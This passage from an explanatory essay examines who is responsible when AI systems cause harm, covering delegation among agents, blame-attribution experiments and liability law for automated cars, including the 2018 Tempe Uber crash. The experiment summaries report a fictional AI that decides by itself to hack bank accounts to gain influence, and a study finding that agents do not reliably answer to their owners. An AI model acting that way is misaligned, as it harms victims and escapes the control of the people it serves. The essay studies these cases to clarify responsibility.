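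Whether Ines is to blame depends on whether a careful pharmacist would have cut those doses, and on whether she knew, or should have known, that the system was learning from her. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, connect responsibility for learning machines with the limits on predicting what they will do. *Learning robots interacting with humans* traces those limits to the fact that learning succeeds only if certain background assumptions hold, and these are only conjectures. The examples a teacher supplies fit many rules. If the patients over 80 whose doses Ines cut also happened to be light, the system might start cutting doses for light patients of any age. Ines could have foreseen that the system would copy her, but she would have had much more trouble foreseeing that it would learn a rule she didn't intend.

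A system can also learn from approvals. If Ines approves doses without looking, and the developer treats every approval as a correct answer, the system will learn to repeat its own errors. The developer decides which corrections and approvals to use, so it has more control over what the system learns than any one person teaching it. Medsker and Virmani note that systems sold as autonomous often depend on continual correction by people such as data annotators and junior staff on short contracts. These people may teach a system every day without having any say in its purpose.

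### Many hands

Tracing responsibility to earlier decisions often means spreading it over many people. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people asked whether the safety driver, the engineers, the company's leaders or the regulators were responsible, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*. Goetze's *Mind the Gap* gives several reasons why it is hard to blame designers, including that they are causally distant from the harm and work in large teams that dilute each person's agency.

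Suppose five people could each have discovered that the dosing system was unsafe for kidney patients: the person who assembled the records, a tester, a regulator's reviewer, the hospital's buyer and the pharmacist who ran a trial. If each catches such a problem 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five miss it about one time in 3,000. If one of them becomes lax and catches it only 30% of the time, they all miss it about one time in 900. But if all five become that lax, perhaps because each trusts the others, they all miss it about one time in six. Each can then truthfully say that their own laxness would hardly have mattered if the others had done their jobs.

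This is a poor excuse, because each of them should have realised the others might be thinking the same way. Still, the five lapses may seem too small to blame anyone for, even though a man has suffered brain damage.

One reply is that people who knowingly act together can each be to blame for the whole result. If the developer's team discussed the missing kidney patients and agreed to release the system anyway, no member can claim to be responsible for only a fraction of the decision. This kind of joint responsibility fits a team better than it fits five people who have never met. Those five may still have a duty to create a way of warning one another, but somebody has to start, and the developer and the regulator are best placed to.

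Another reply is to blame the organisation, which is a natural candidate if List is right that a company can itself bear responsibility. The company decides how its employees' work fits together, so it can be at fault for a system of checks in which everyone relies on everyone else, even if no employee did anything seriously wrong. Blaming the company doesn't excuse a manager who hid a bad test result.

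When several organisations are involved, each can point to another. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) describe how weapons manufacturers usually claim that the user is responsible, while a commander may say that the weapon malfunctioned or had limits. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes that, when nobody seems to be responsible, responsibility should go mainly to people who had control at an earlier stage and expected to benefit personally. Control has to matter more than benefit here, because benefit is a better reason for making someone pay than for blaming them. A patient also expects to benefit from the dosing system, but that doesn't make him responsible for his own overdose.

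Hanson (2008), in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, rejects the search for the right individual to hold responsible. He thinks moral responsibility can belong to an "extended agency" made up of people and things, such as Ines and the dosing system together. He treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility and takes a consequentialist view of it, judging it by its results. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replies that even a consequentialist needs a reason to hold an object responsible beyond the fact that the outcome required it.

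Giere has the better argument. The drug was necessary for the overdose, but nobody blames it. Hanson's view does draw attention to how much Ines's behaviour depends on the tool she uses. But if the family blames Ines and the system as a unit, only Ines can feel the blame or answer their questions, so the view could make her a moral crumple zone.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Sometimes a patient is harmed even though everyone took due care. The law can still require someone to pay compensation, and some philosophers think people can also take moral responsibility without having done anything wrong.

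The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejects this and defends a weaker claim, that people can make themselves answerable for a harm, even after it has happened, by declaring that they will answer for it, much as people give permission by consenting. The hospital's chief pharmacist could make such a declaration to the injured man's family, and would then owe them an account of what went wrong.

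Goetze argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design, even if they are not to blame for the harm, because they are morally entangled with those systems. Parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window are in a similar position. They may have done nothing wrong, but they would be at fault if they walked away. The comparison suits a lead designer better than an engineer who spent three weeks on the screen layout. If all 400 people who worked on a system were equally entangled with it, the family would have far too many people to ask, which is the problem Kiener describes.

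A third proposal comes from Thomas Hobbes's theory of representation in *Leviathan* (1651). When a representative acts with someone's authority, that person "owns" the act. Fleming's *Reply to Critics* explains that authorising an actor means granting it the right to represent, and that authority separates representatives from impersonators. Applied to machines, the theory makes the developer or user the owner of whatever the machine does with their authority. One attraction is that companies could not escape responsibility by building machines that are hard to predict.

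However, Hobbes held that an agreement does not bind people if their representative had no authority to make it. The hospital authorised the dosing system to choose safe doses. If the system's authority covers only safe doses, once again nobody owns the overdose. If it covers everything the system does, the hospital owns acts it could not have foreseen, and "owning" them begins to look like a duty to pay compensation.

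A promise to take responsibility can create a moral responsibility or only a debt, depending partly on who makes it. Suppose a rich stranger tells the family that he takes full responsibility for the overdose. He can pay them, but his promise doesn't make the overdose his fault, and he has no decision to explain. If the chief pharmacist makes the same promise, it doesn't make the overdose her fault either. But she chose the system, so she can explain why she trusted it, which an insurer paying on her behalf could not do. So she owes the family more than money, and if she later refuses to meet them, she is to blame for refusing.

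A promise made before any harm can do more, because it gives the person new duties. If the chief pharmacist promises to monitor the system's errors and then ignores ten reports of overdoses, she is to blame for an eleventh overdose that she could have prevented. It would be unfair to ask for such a promise from someone without the power to keep it. If the hospital made Ines sign a form accepting responsibility for a system that she could neither inspect nor stop, her signature would make her easier to blame without giving her any more control.

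### Agents that delegate to other agents

AI agents can now pass parts of a job to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework in which delegating a task includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. An AI agent can be given authority and a role, but it cannot take on blame unless it is a moral agent.

Errors also add up in long chains of agents. If a job passes through ten agents, each right 99% of the time with independent errors, about one job in ten contains an error, even though each supplier can truthfully call its own agent 99% reliable. The person who put the chain together is in the best position to test it as a whole. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly places ultimate responsibility on the agent that coordinates the others, which stands in for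 its designer's intentions, and says that agent should reject false results from its tools. This approach is harder to apply if the agents choose one another during the job, because there may be nobody who chose that particular chain.

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a framework in the journal *Digital Society* in which "responsibility cascade" means the loss of moral responsibility from one step of such a workflow to the next. People's control and knowledge plausibly diminish along a chain, since someone who instructs the first agent may have no idea what the fifth will do. But letting an agent recruit others without limit is a single decision with foreseeable risks. A person who makes it carelessly resembles the engineer in Königs's example, who sent out a vehicle without trying to find out what it might do.

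Attempts to trace responsibility may also start with the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that people and agents often treat an agent's owner as the responsible party, although the agents don't reliably behave as if they answer to that owner. In one case, someone other than the owner made the request. When agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility is spread across owners, users and designers, and the paper doesn't settle how to divide it.

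Companies that sell programming agents have a simpler answer, which is to treat whatever the agent does as what the user intended, however much the agent decided by itself. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found this in their terms of service. A contract can settle who pays, though Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that gaps in legal liability remain, especially for model developers. But a contract cannot settle who had control. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* suggests recording separately who started an action, who approved the plan, who carried out the change and who released it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) also argues for records that let people trace responsibility and intervene. Such records would help with the problem of many hands, but a record that Ines approved a plan would not show whether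 she had time to read it.

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who responded agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, agreed, warning that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala, of United Nations University, strongly disagreed. These are a small panel's opinions of a strongly worded statement, not evidence that any particular form of governance has failed.

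Some evidence supports Chesterman's worry. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, report a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described an AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. Calling the AI an employee seems to have made managers check less carefully, which is a reason for organisations to avoid doing so.

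The article on the expert panel recommended naming a human accountable for every decision, and also governing the whole system, including its developers and deployers. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility, and that the person named may be an employee with little power. It describes interviews that Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee held with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. In one arrangement, the AI made the decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. Some workers had to answer for decisions they could neither change nor fully explain, though 16 interviews cannot show how common this is.

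Naming a person to answer for every decision is also unrealistic when agents make so many. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, so even 10,000 named people would each have had to answer for about 100,000 that month. It would be more useful to name the people who decide what the agents may do and whether they may delegate, and to give those people the power to stop the agents.

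## Whom do people blame as the machine gains autonomy?

Researchers have run many experiments on whom people blame when a person and a machine cause harm together. Most describe an accident in a few paragraphs and ask participants to rate each party on a numerical scale. The ratings are evidence of what people think, but they cannot settle who is actually to blame or who must pay. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of AI-assisted legal decisions, likewise states that such judgements concern perceived accountability, not legal liability. They still matter, because jurors, managers and voters make similar ones.

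### Who chose the crime?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about a fictional theft in which a widely used AI hacked into hundreds of accounts at a bank, costing the bank and its clients millions. Three versions of the story differed in what a user had done. In the first, he told the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at that bank. In the second, he asked it only to make money quickly, and it chose hacking on its own. In the third, he told the AI that he wanted funds for a political campaign but asked for nothing, and it decided to steal money to increase its own influence.

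About 160 people each read one version. They rated Henry and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily or neither.

| Who chose what | Blame: Henry | Blame: AI | Cause: Henry | Cause: AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Henry chose the goal and the means | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 |
| Henry chose the goal, the AI the means | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 |

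Blame shifted when the AI chose the means, but the averages for the last two versions are almost identical. With just over 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten points between those versions. Henry's score never came near zero. He scored 49 for telling a chatbot about his political plans, which is hard to justify by anything he did. Participants may have suspected him of more than the story stated, or chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

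The second version gave the AI a choice, but it also had Henry ask for money rather than order a theft. Henry's blame may therefore have fallen as much because he did less wrong as because the machine had more autonomy. The rise in the AI's blame from 47 to 74 is better evidence that choice matters, because the AI hacked the same bank in both versions.

### The same act by a person and by a machine

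In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. When the AI told Henry to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 57. When it told him only to make money and he chose to hack the bank, they rated his blame at 94 and the AI's at 26.

People judged the human more harshly than the machine, both for giving the instruction and for acting on it. After a vague instruction, whoever decided to hack the bank scored 94 if human and 74 if artificial, while whoever gave the instruction scored 50 if human and 26 if artificial. When the instruction was explicit, Henry, the human, scored 87 whether he gave the order or obeyed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human can refuse an order more easily than a machine can.

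In other experiments, people did not always judge humans more harshly than machines. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 people in one experiment and 317 in another read about crashes in which either a person or a machine had been driving. Overall, they blamed the machine somewhat more for the same mistakes. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) reports three experiments with 628 people on driving, medicine and military decisions. Blame depended on who had violated a norm, not on whether the offender was a human or a machine.

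Differences in the studies' setups may explain part of the disagreement. Franklin and colleagues' participants judged one driver at a time, so those who read about a machine had no human driver to blame instead. Carro and Lagnado's participants could always blame a human, Henry.

### Adding a developer

Carro and Lagnado next added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where the AI chose to hack the bank, the developer had failed to run adequate security tests, which could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Henry's at 36. Henry had scored 50 in the story without a developer, but the new story also revealed that he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The drop in his score was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had recruited the two groups separately. The AI's score did not fall significantly.

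In the version where Henry ordered the hack, the developer knew the AI could suggest attacks on banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. The developer scored 78, about the same as for inadequate testing, and Henry scored 88.

Henry's blame fell further when the story described the AI in more detail, as a language model that planned the hack and a separate software tool that carried it out. When his instruction was vague, participants rated blame at 70 for the model, 79 for the tool and 28 for Henry. His conduct and knowledge had not changed. A lawyer might therefore make a user look less guilty by describing an AI system as a chain of components.

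Someone else's failure to run tests should not make Henry less blameworthy, but participants seem to have let one party's blame affect another's. Meier and colleagues also found that people who blamed one agent more blamed the other less. The total blame was not fixed, however. In the story of the vague instruction, the scores add up to about 123 without the developer and 187 with the developer.

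An earlier paper, *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, found a similar shift in blame. When the AI or robot was completely autonomous rather than supervised, participants judged a supervisor less responsible and everyone else connected with the machine more responsible.

Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still held the developer responsible when the AI had chosen the crime. The results show that people can find someone to blame, but the gap Matthias described is about whether anyone deserves blame, and this developer plainly did. A better test would be a story whose developer had taken every reasonable precaution. If participants still blamed the developer, they might only be looking for a scapegoat.

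### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly who had decided what, which a real investigation may be unable to establish. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants were not told who was at fault. In the experiments, a bank employee assesses loan applications with either an AI or another person, and an audit finds that the team made an error. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the employee). Some imagined being the employee, and others read about someone else.

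| Participants in the experiment | Who the employee was | Error | Employee's share with an AI | Employee's share with a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 302 | The participant | Discrimination | 48 | 41 |
| 602 | Someone else | Falsified financial information | 66 | 51 |
| 602 | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
| 296 | The participant | Loans too large to repay | 59 | 48 |
| 601 | Someone else | Discrimination | 64 | 55 |
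| 601 | The participant | Discrimination | 56 | 45 |

People gave the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. In the first experiment, though, participants still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each teammate seems to plan the work and make decisions without consulting anyone. They argue that people see an AI as confined by its instructions and its place in the organisation, and so infer that the person must have had the discretion. In the second experiment, participants rated the employee as more autonomous than the AI. In a statistical analysis, this difference in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of extra responsibility assigned to the employee.

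The fourth experiment tested the rival explanation that people hold the AI less responsible because they think it has less of a mind. Participants did rate it as having less of a mind, but these ratings did not explain how they assigned responsibility. The third experiment found no sign that people took on responsibility because working with an AI threatened their self-worth.

An experiment that changed perceived autonomy would provide stronger evidence for its role. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, using similar sliders, so some may have called the employee more autonomous to justify the answer they had just given.

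People may blame whoever they think made the choice. That would explain why one paper finds more blame for the AI while the other finds that an AI teammate increases the human's responsibility. When people read that the AI decided to rob a bank, they blame it more than its user. When they aren't told who made the mistake, they assume that the person had more say than the machine. A direct test of this explanation would be to tell half of the participants in the loan experiment that the AI had rejected the applicants by itself. The papers also made different comparisons, since Carro and Lagnado compared Henry with the AI, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee who had an AI teammate with one who had a human teammate.

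One experiment that used a game instead of a story found no such effect. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide money with someone who has no say. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, gave the decision to two players jointly, either two people or a person and a machine. People felt as responsible and as guilty with a machine partner as with a human one. Each player's contribution may be easier to see in a game than in an office, so people would rely less on assumptions about who was in charge.

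### The driver who could have taken over

Partly automated cars are a harsher case, because the driver is supposed to supervise and may get almost no warning before having to take over. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people with driving licences. Each read about Robyn, whose car had driven itself successfully for a long time before it encountered an unfamiliar situation and signalled Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn did not, and the car crashed.

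The versions differed in what Robyn was doing beforehand. In one, Robyn was watching the road. In the others, Robyn was looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants recognised that a distracted driver would be less aware and less able to avoid the crash, but they held the distracted driver more responsible than the attentive one. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference. In the researchers' statistical model, the driver's responsibility was about 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's on a 100-point scale. Distraction did not significantly change these gaps, so people put most of the responsibility on the driver even when the driver had been watching the road.

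Beckers and colleagues think that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome, and that the participants' judgements may therefore be unreasonable. This view is too generous to the driver who was reading the news. Like a drunk driver, that driver could not react in time because of an earlier choice. The objection to blame is stronger when the driver's mind wandered, and strongest when the driver was paying attention but still had too little time to react.

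Participants may not have known how hard it is to supervise a partly automated vehicle. The stories did not mention the research on this, and 201 of the 250 participants never or rarely drove one. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held Robyn less responsible.

People blame drivers less for mistakes made in difficult conditions. In Franklin and colleagues' second experiment, blame averaged about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unusual ones and 47 in complex ones. The drivers in the stories were either fully human or fully automated, and blame fell for both. People seem more willing to excuse a driver who faces a hard problem on the road than one who was not ready to take over.

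Beckers and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which people held the vehicle or its maker responsible, rather than the driver, when the car had no steering wheel, pedals or button for overriding it. When the driver could override the car, people held the driver about as responsible as someone driving by hand. A steering wheel can therefore keep blame on a driver who has no time to use it. Similarly, the drone operators with several useless options felt more responsible than those with one.

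### Machines that only give warnings

People can hold an AI responsible even when it controls nothing. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose AI assistant could only give warnings, either by voice or by making the steering wheel vibrate. Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100.

After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the AI assistant had been on than if it had been off, and the AI 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points above the AI. When the driver avoided a crash, they rated the AI about as responsible as the driver, and 86 points more responsible than after a crash. They gave the AI much more credit than blame, even though they agreed that it was only a tool. It made no difference whether the AI spoke or vibrated.

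In a follow-up with 194 people, the warning aid did not use AI. People did not rate the aid as more responsible when it was switched on, but they rated the driver's responsibility 17 points lower. Longin and colleagues treat this drop as no effect because it was not statistically significant. But 17 is not very far from 28, so the evidence that people hold AI partly responsible is better than the evidence that AI makes them hold the driver less responsible.

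These results fit poorly with the idea that people blame whoever made the choice, because a warning aid makes very few choices. The word "AI" may make people think the machine has more freedom than it does. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour did not directly contribute to the task, so a machine may attract more blame or credit just by looking autonomous.

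### Doing the work and watching it

The person operating a machine and a person watching may assign blame differently. In *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), participants came to a laboratory in pairs, and one of them, the actor, made decisions with help from an automated system while the other observed. Actors tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations. Observers gave too little weight to how good the system was when judging how much the actor had contributed. An observer could therefore blame an operator who had rightly trusted a good machine, as some of the dairy operator's colleagues may have done.

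Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth experiment found a similar difference, although its participants only imagined doing the work. They gave themselves 56 points of responsibility and another employee 64 when the teammate was an AI, compared with 45 and 55 when the teammate was human. People were more lenient towards themselves in both cases, and having an AI teammate raised both figures by about the same amount.

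After an overdose, Ines will therefore probably see herself as less responsible than her manager does. Neither is automatically right, because Ines knows more about what was on her screen and how much time she had, but she also has more reason to make excuses.

### Choice matters more than skill

The bank hack and loan stories did not vary how good the machine was at its task, so they are not direct evidence of how blame changes as machines become more capable. The available evidence suggests that people care less about a machine's skill than about its apparent freedom to choose. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, 50 people read the vague-instruction story and explained their ratings. About 20% of the explanations referred to autonomy and only 6% to capability. In Franklin and colleagues' second experiment, how strongly participants expected a mistake accounted for only about 1% of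 the variation in blame. Douer and Meyer's observers also gave too little weight to the system's ability.

If the dosing system became ten times more accurate and Ines still approved every dose, people would probably blame her about as much as before for any overdose that got through. They would probably blame her less if the hospital let the system send doses by itself and took away her power to stop them, even if the system were no more accurate.

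The effect of perceived autonomy on blame remains hard to test. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with a total of 1,153 people. In the third, they tried to change how autonomous an AI seemed but failed, so the study could not show whether perceived autonomy affects blame. Whether participants blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who thought it did blamed the AI as much as the people involved, and the others declined to blame it.

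Few participants may therefore have given an AI a score near its average. If 40% of participants gave it 0 and the rest gave it 78, the average would be 47, the AI's score when Henry ordered the hack. Lima and colleagues also found that an openly discriminatory explanation from an AI increased the blame on its developers and users but not on the AI. How much some people blame a machine may depend more on what they think machines are than on what the machine did.

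Nearly all of these experiments used short written stories and online volunteers, many of them from Britain or the United States. Like the mock jurors who read about radiologists, the participants knew that the events were invented and had to accept as fact things that the parties to a real case would dispute, such as whether the AI decided on its own to hack the bank.

Some studies also combined different kinds of responsibility in one measure. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that could include causal, moral, legal and role responsibility. In their second experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues averaged three answers: whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. A participant who thought the employee had caused the error but did not deserve punishment could get the same score as one who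 thought both teammates were equally responsible in every sense.

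## When does the law stop holding the driver of an automated car liable?

The driver of an automated car usually stops being liable for how it drives once the law no longer requires the driver to watch the road. Road law is the clearest case of liability passing from an operator to somebody else, because some legislatures have specified exactly when this happens.

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, the car may steer, brake and keep its distance, but a person must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when asked. A Level 4 car also drives itself only in certain places or conditions, but it can stop safely without anyone's help. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can.

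The most important legal line is between Levels 2 and 3. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, explains in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that systems at Level 2 and below only assist a driver, who is always responsible for noticing hazards and responding to them. At Level 3 and above, the system takes over the whole driving task, even if only temporarily.

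A Level 2 car that almost never makes a mistake is still Level 2 if its maker designed it for a driver who watches the road, because the levels don't measure how well a car drives. The level also doesn't always determine who has to watch. Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* lists an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as Level 3, but Uber required the person in the driver's seat to watch the road throughout.

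### How Britain plans to transfer liability

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs someone to watch it therefore doesn't count as self-driving, even if that person rarely has to act.

The government can authorise a car that drives to an acceptably safe standard, with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The car must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorisation covers particular features in particular places and circumstances, so a car might qualify only on motorways in dry weather. It also states whether each feature needs a person in the car who can take over.

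Suppose Leila's car has a feature of this kind for motorways. While the feature is on and she is in a position to take control, she is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously. For most other purposes the law still treats her as the driver, so she must be sober and hold a licence.

The car may ask her to take back control, which the Act calls a transition demand. It must give her enough time to prepare and take over, and keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. If she does nothing, the car must sound or show a further alert and then deal safely with her failure to respond. In the experiment by Beckers and colleagues, Robyn's car demanded an immediate takeover, and a car designed to do that could not meet these requirements.

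| What happens | Does Leila keep her immunity? |
| --- | --- |
| The car speeds while it is driving itself | Yes |
| The car speeds after asking her to take over, but before her time runs out | Yes |
| She takes over in time, but cannot avoid an offence that the car's earlier driving has caused | Yes, if she drives as well as a careful and competent driver would |
| Her time runs out, and an offence follows although the car responds as its authorisation requires | No |
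| Her time runs out, and the car causes an offence by failing to deal safely with the situation | Yes |
| She tampers with the car so that the feature works on roads where it is not authorised | No |

To claim the immunity in court, Leila must normally prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her time to take over had not run out. She will probably depend on the car's records to prove this.

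Each authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. The company must be competent and financially sound. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it must disclose, but it does not automatically replace Leila as the defendant in a speeding case.

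Some cars will have no user-in-charge, so everyone inside will be a passenger. For these cars, a second licensed company, the "no-user-in-charge operator", must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. According to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the operator's tasks include keeping the car roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns. The self-driving entity is still responsible for how the car drives.

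Leila's immunity covers criminal offences and penalty charges, but not compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured by an insured car that was officially recognised as self-driving and was driving itself. The insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to find out first whether Leila or the company made the mistake.

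### What is in force

Nobody in Britain has this immunity yet, because the government cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it would receive the statement in 2027. The law firm CMS expects the full scheme, including authorisation, in the second half of that year.

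One part of the Act is already in operation. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run automated passenger services (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). In London, the national government needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, to issue a permit. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that no fully driverless passenger service had opened in Europe.

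Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 under an older kind of licence. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible for the car even while the software is driving.

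If Wayve halved its software's error rate, these drivers would be just as liable as before. Their liability would end if the companies obtained a permit for driverless journeys and took the drivers out, even if the software had not changed. How well the software drives still matters, because a regulator should not remove the driver from a car that drives badly. But even when a car drives well enough to make removing the driver reasonable, someone has to decide to do it.

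Under the British Act, the government may also withdraw a car's authorisation, and the person in the driver's seat then becomes an ordinary driver again. The Act protects people who could not reasonably have known about the change.

### Germany and the United States

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers of highly automated cars to turn away from the traffic while the system is driving. But they must stay alert enough to take over without delay, either when the system signals them to or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer be used as intended. If a storm has torn down the road signs and the system has not detected this, a German driver may be at fault for not taking over, while a British user-in-charge who had received no demand to take over would keep her immunity.

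Under German law, too, the driver remains the driver while the system is steering. An injured person can claim from the car's keeper, usually its owner, who is liable even if not at fault. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. If an automated system was driving, the law doubles the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million.

In 2021, Germany added rules for driverless cars in approved areas. Each car must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously, but must react when the car signals a problem.

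American states differ on who or what counts as the operator of a car when its automated driving system is engaged. Florida deems the system itself to be the operator. A Texas law of 2017 instead gave that role to the system's owner for the purposes of traffic law. The Texas rule is more useful when there is a fine, because software can't pay it. Florida's rule makes clear that the passenger isn't driving, but another rule has to identify the company that will pay.

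In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, officers in the state have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the car's manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not a fine, but the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit. This system suits a fleet better than ticketing a driver, since one software fault may cause the same illegal turn in hundreds of cars.

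### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

NTSB investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and it disregarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never correctly predicted her path. It detected that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second at that point, in case the alarm was false and to give the driver time to act.

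Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of it looking down towards the phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking or steering to avoid her. Vasquez's lawyers said she was instead looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

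The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car. It listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing causes. Five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras in the cars filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

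Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county. Polk (2019) wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but didn't explain why. The local office then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Houck reports that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

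Vasquez had more control than some of the operators whom Elish calls moral crumple zones. She could see the road, had a working brake and would probably have had time to use it. But her guilt doesn't show that Uber was innocent. Her lawyer told the judge that a crash was only a matter of time after the company removed the second crew member. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. A court can judge a single assigned duty more easily than a long series of decisions about radar, braking and staffing. If Uber had run the same software with an empty driver's seat, Herzberg would probably still have died, and prosecutors would have had no safety driver to charge.

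### The driver and the maker share the bill

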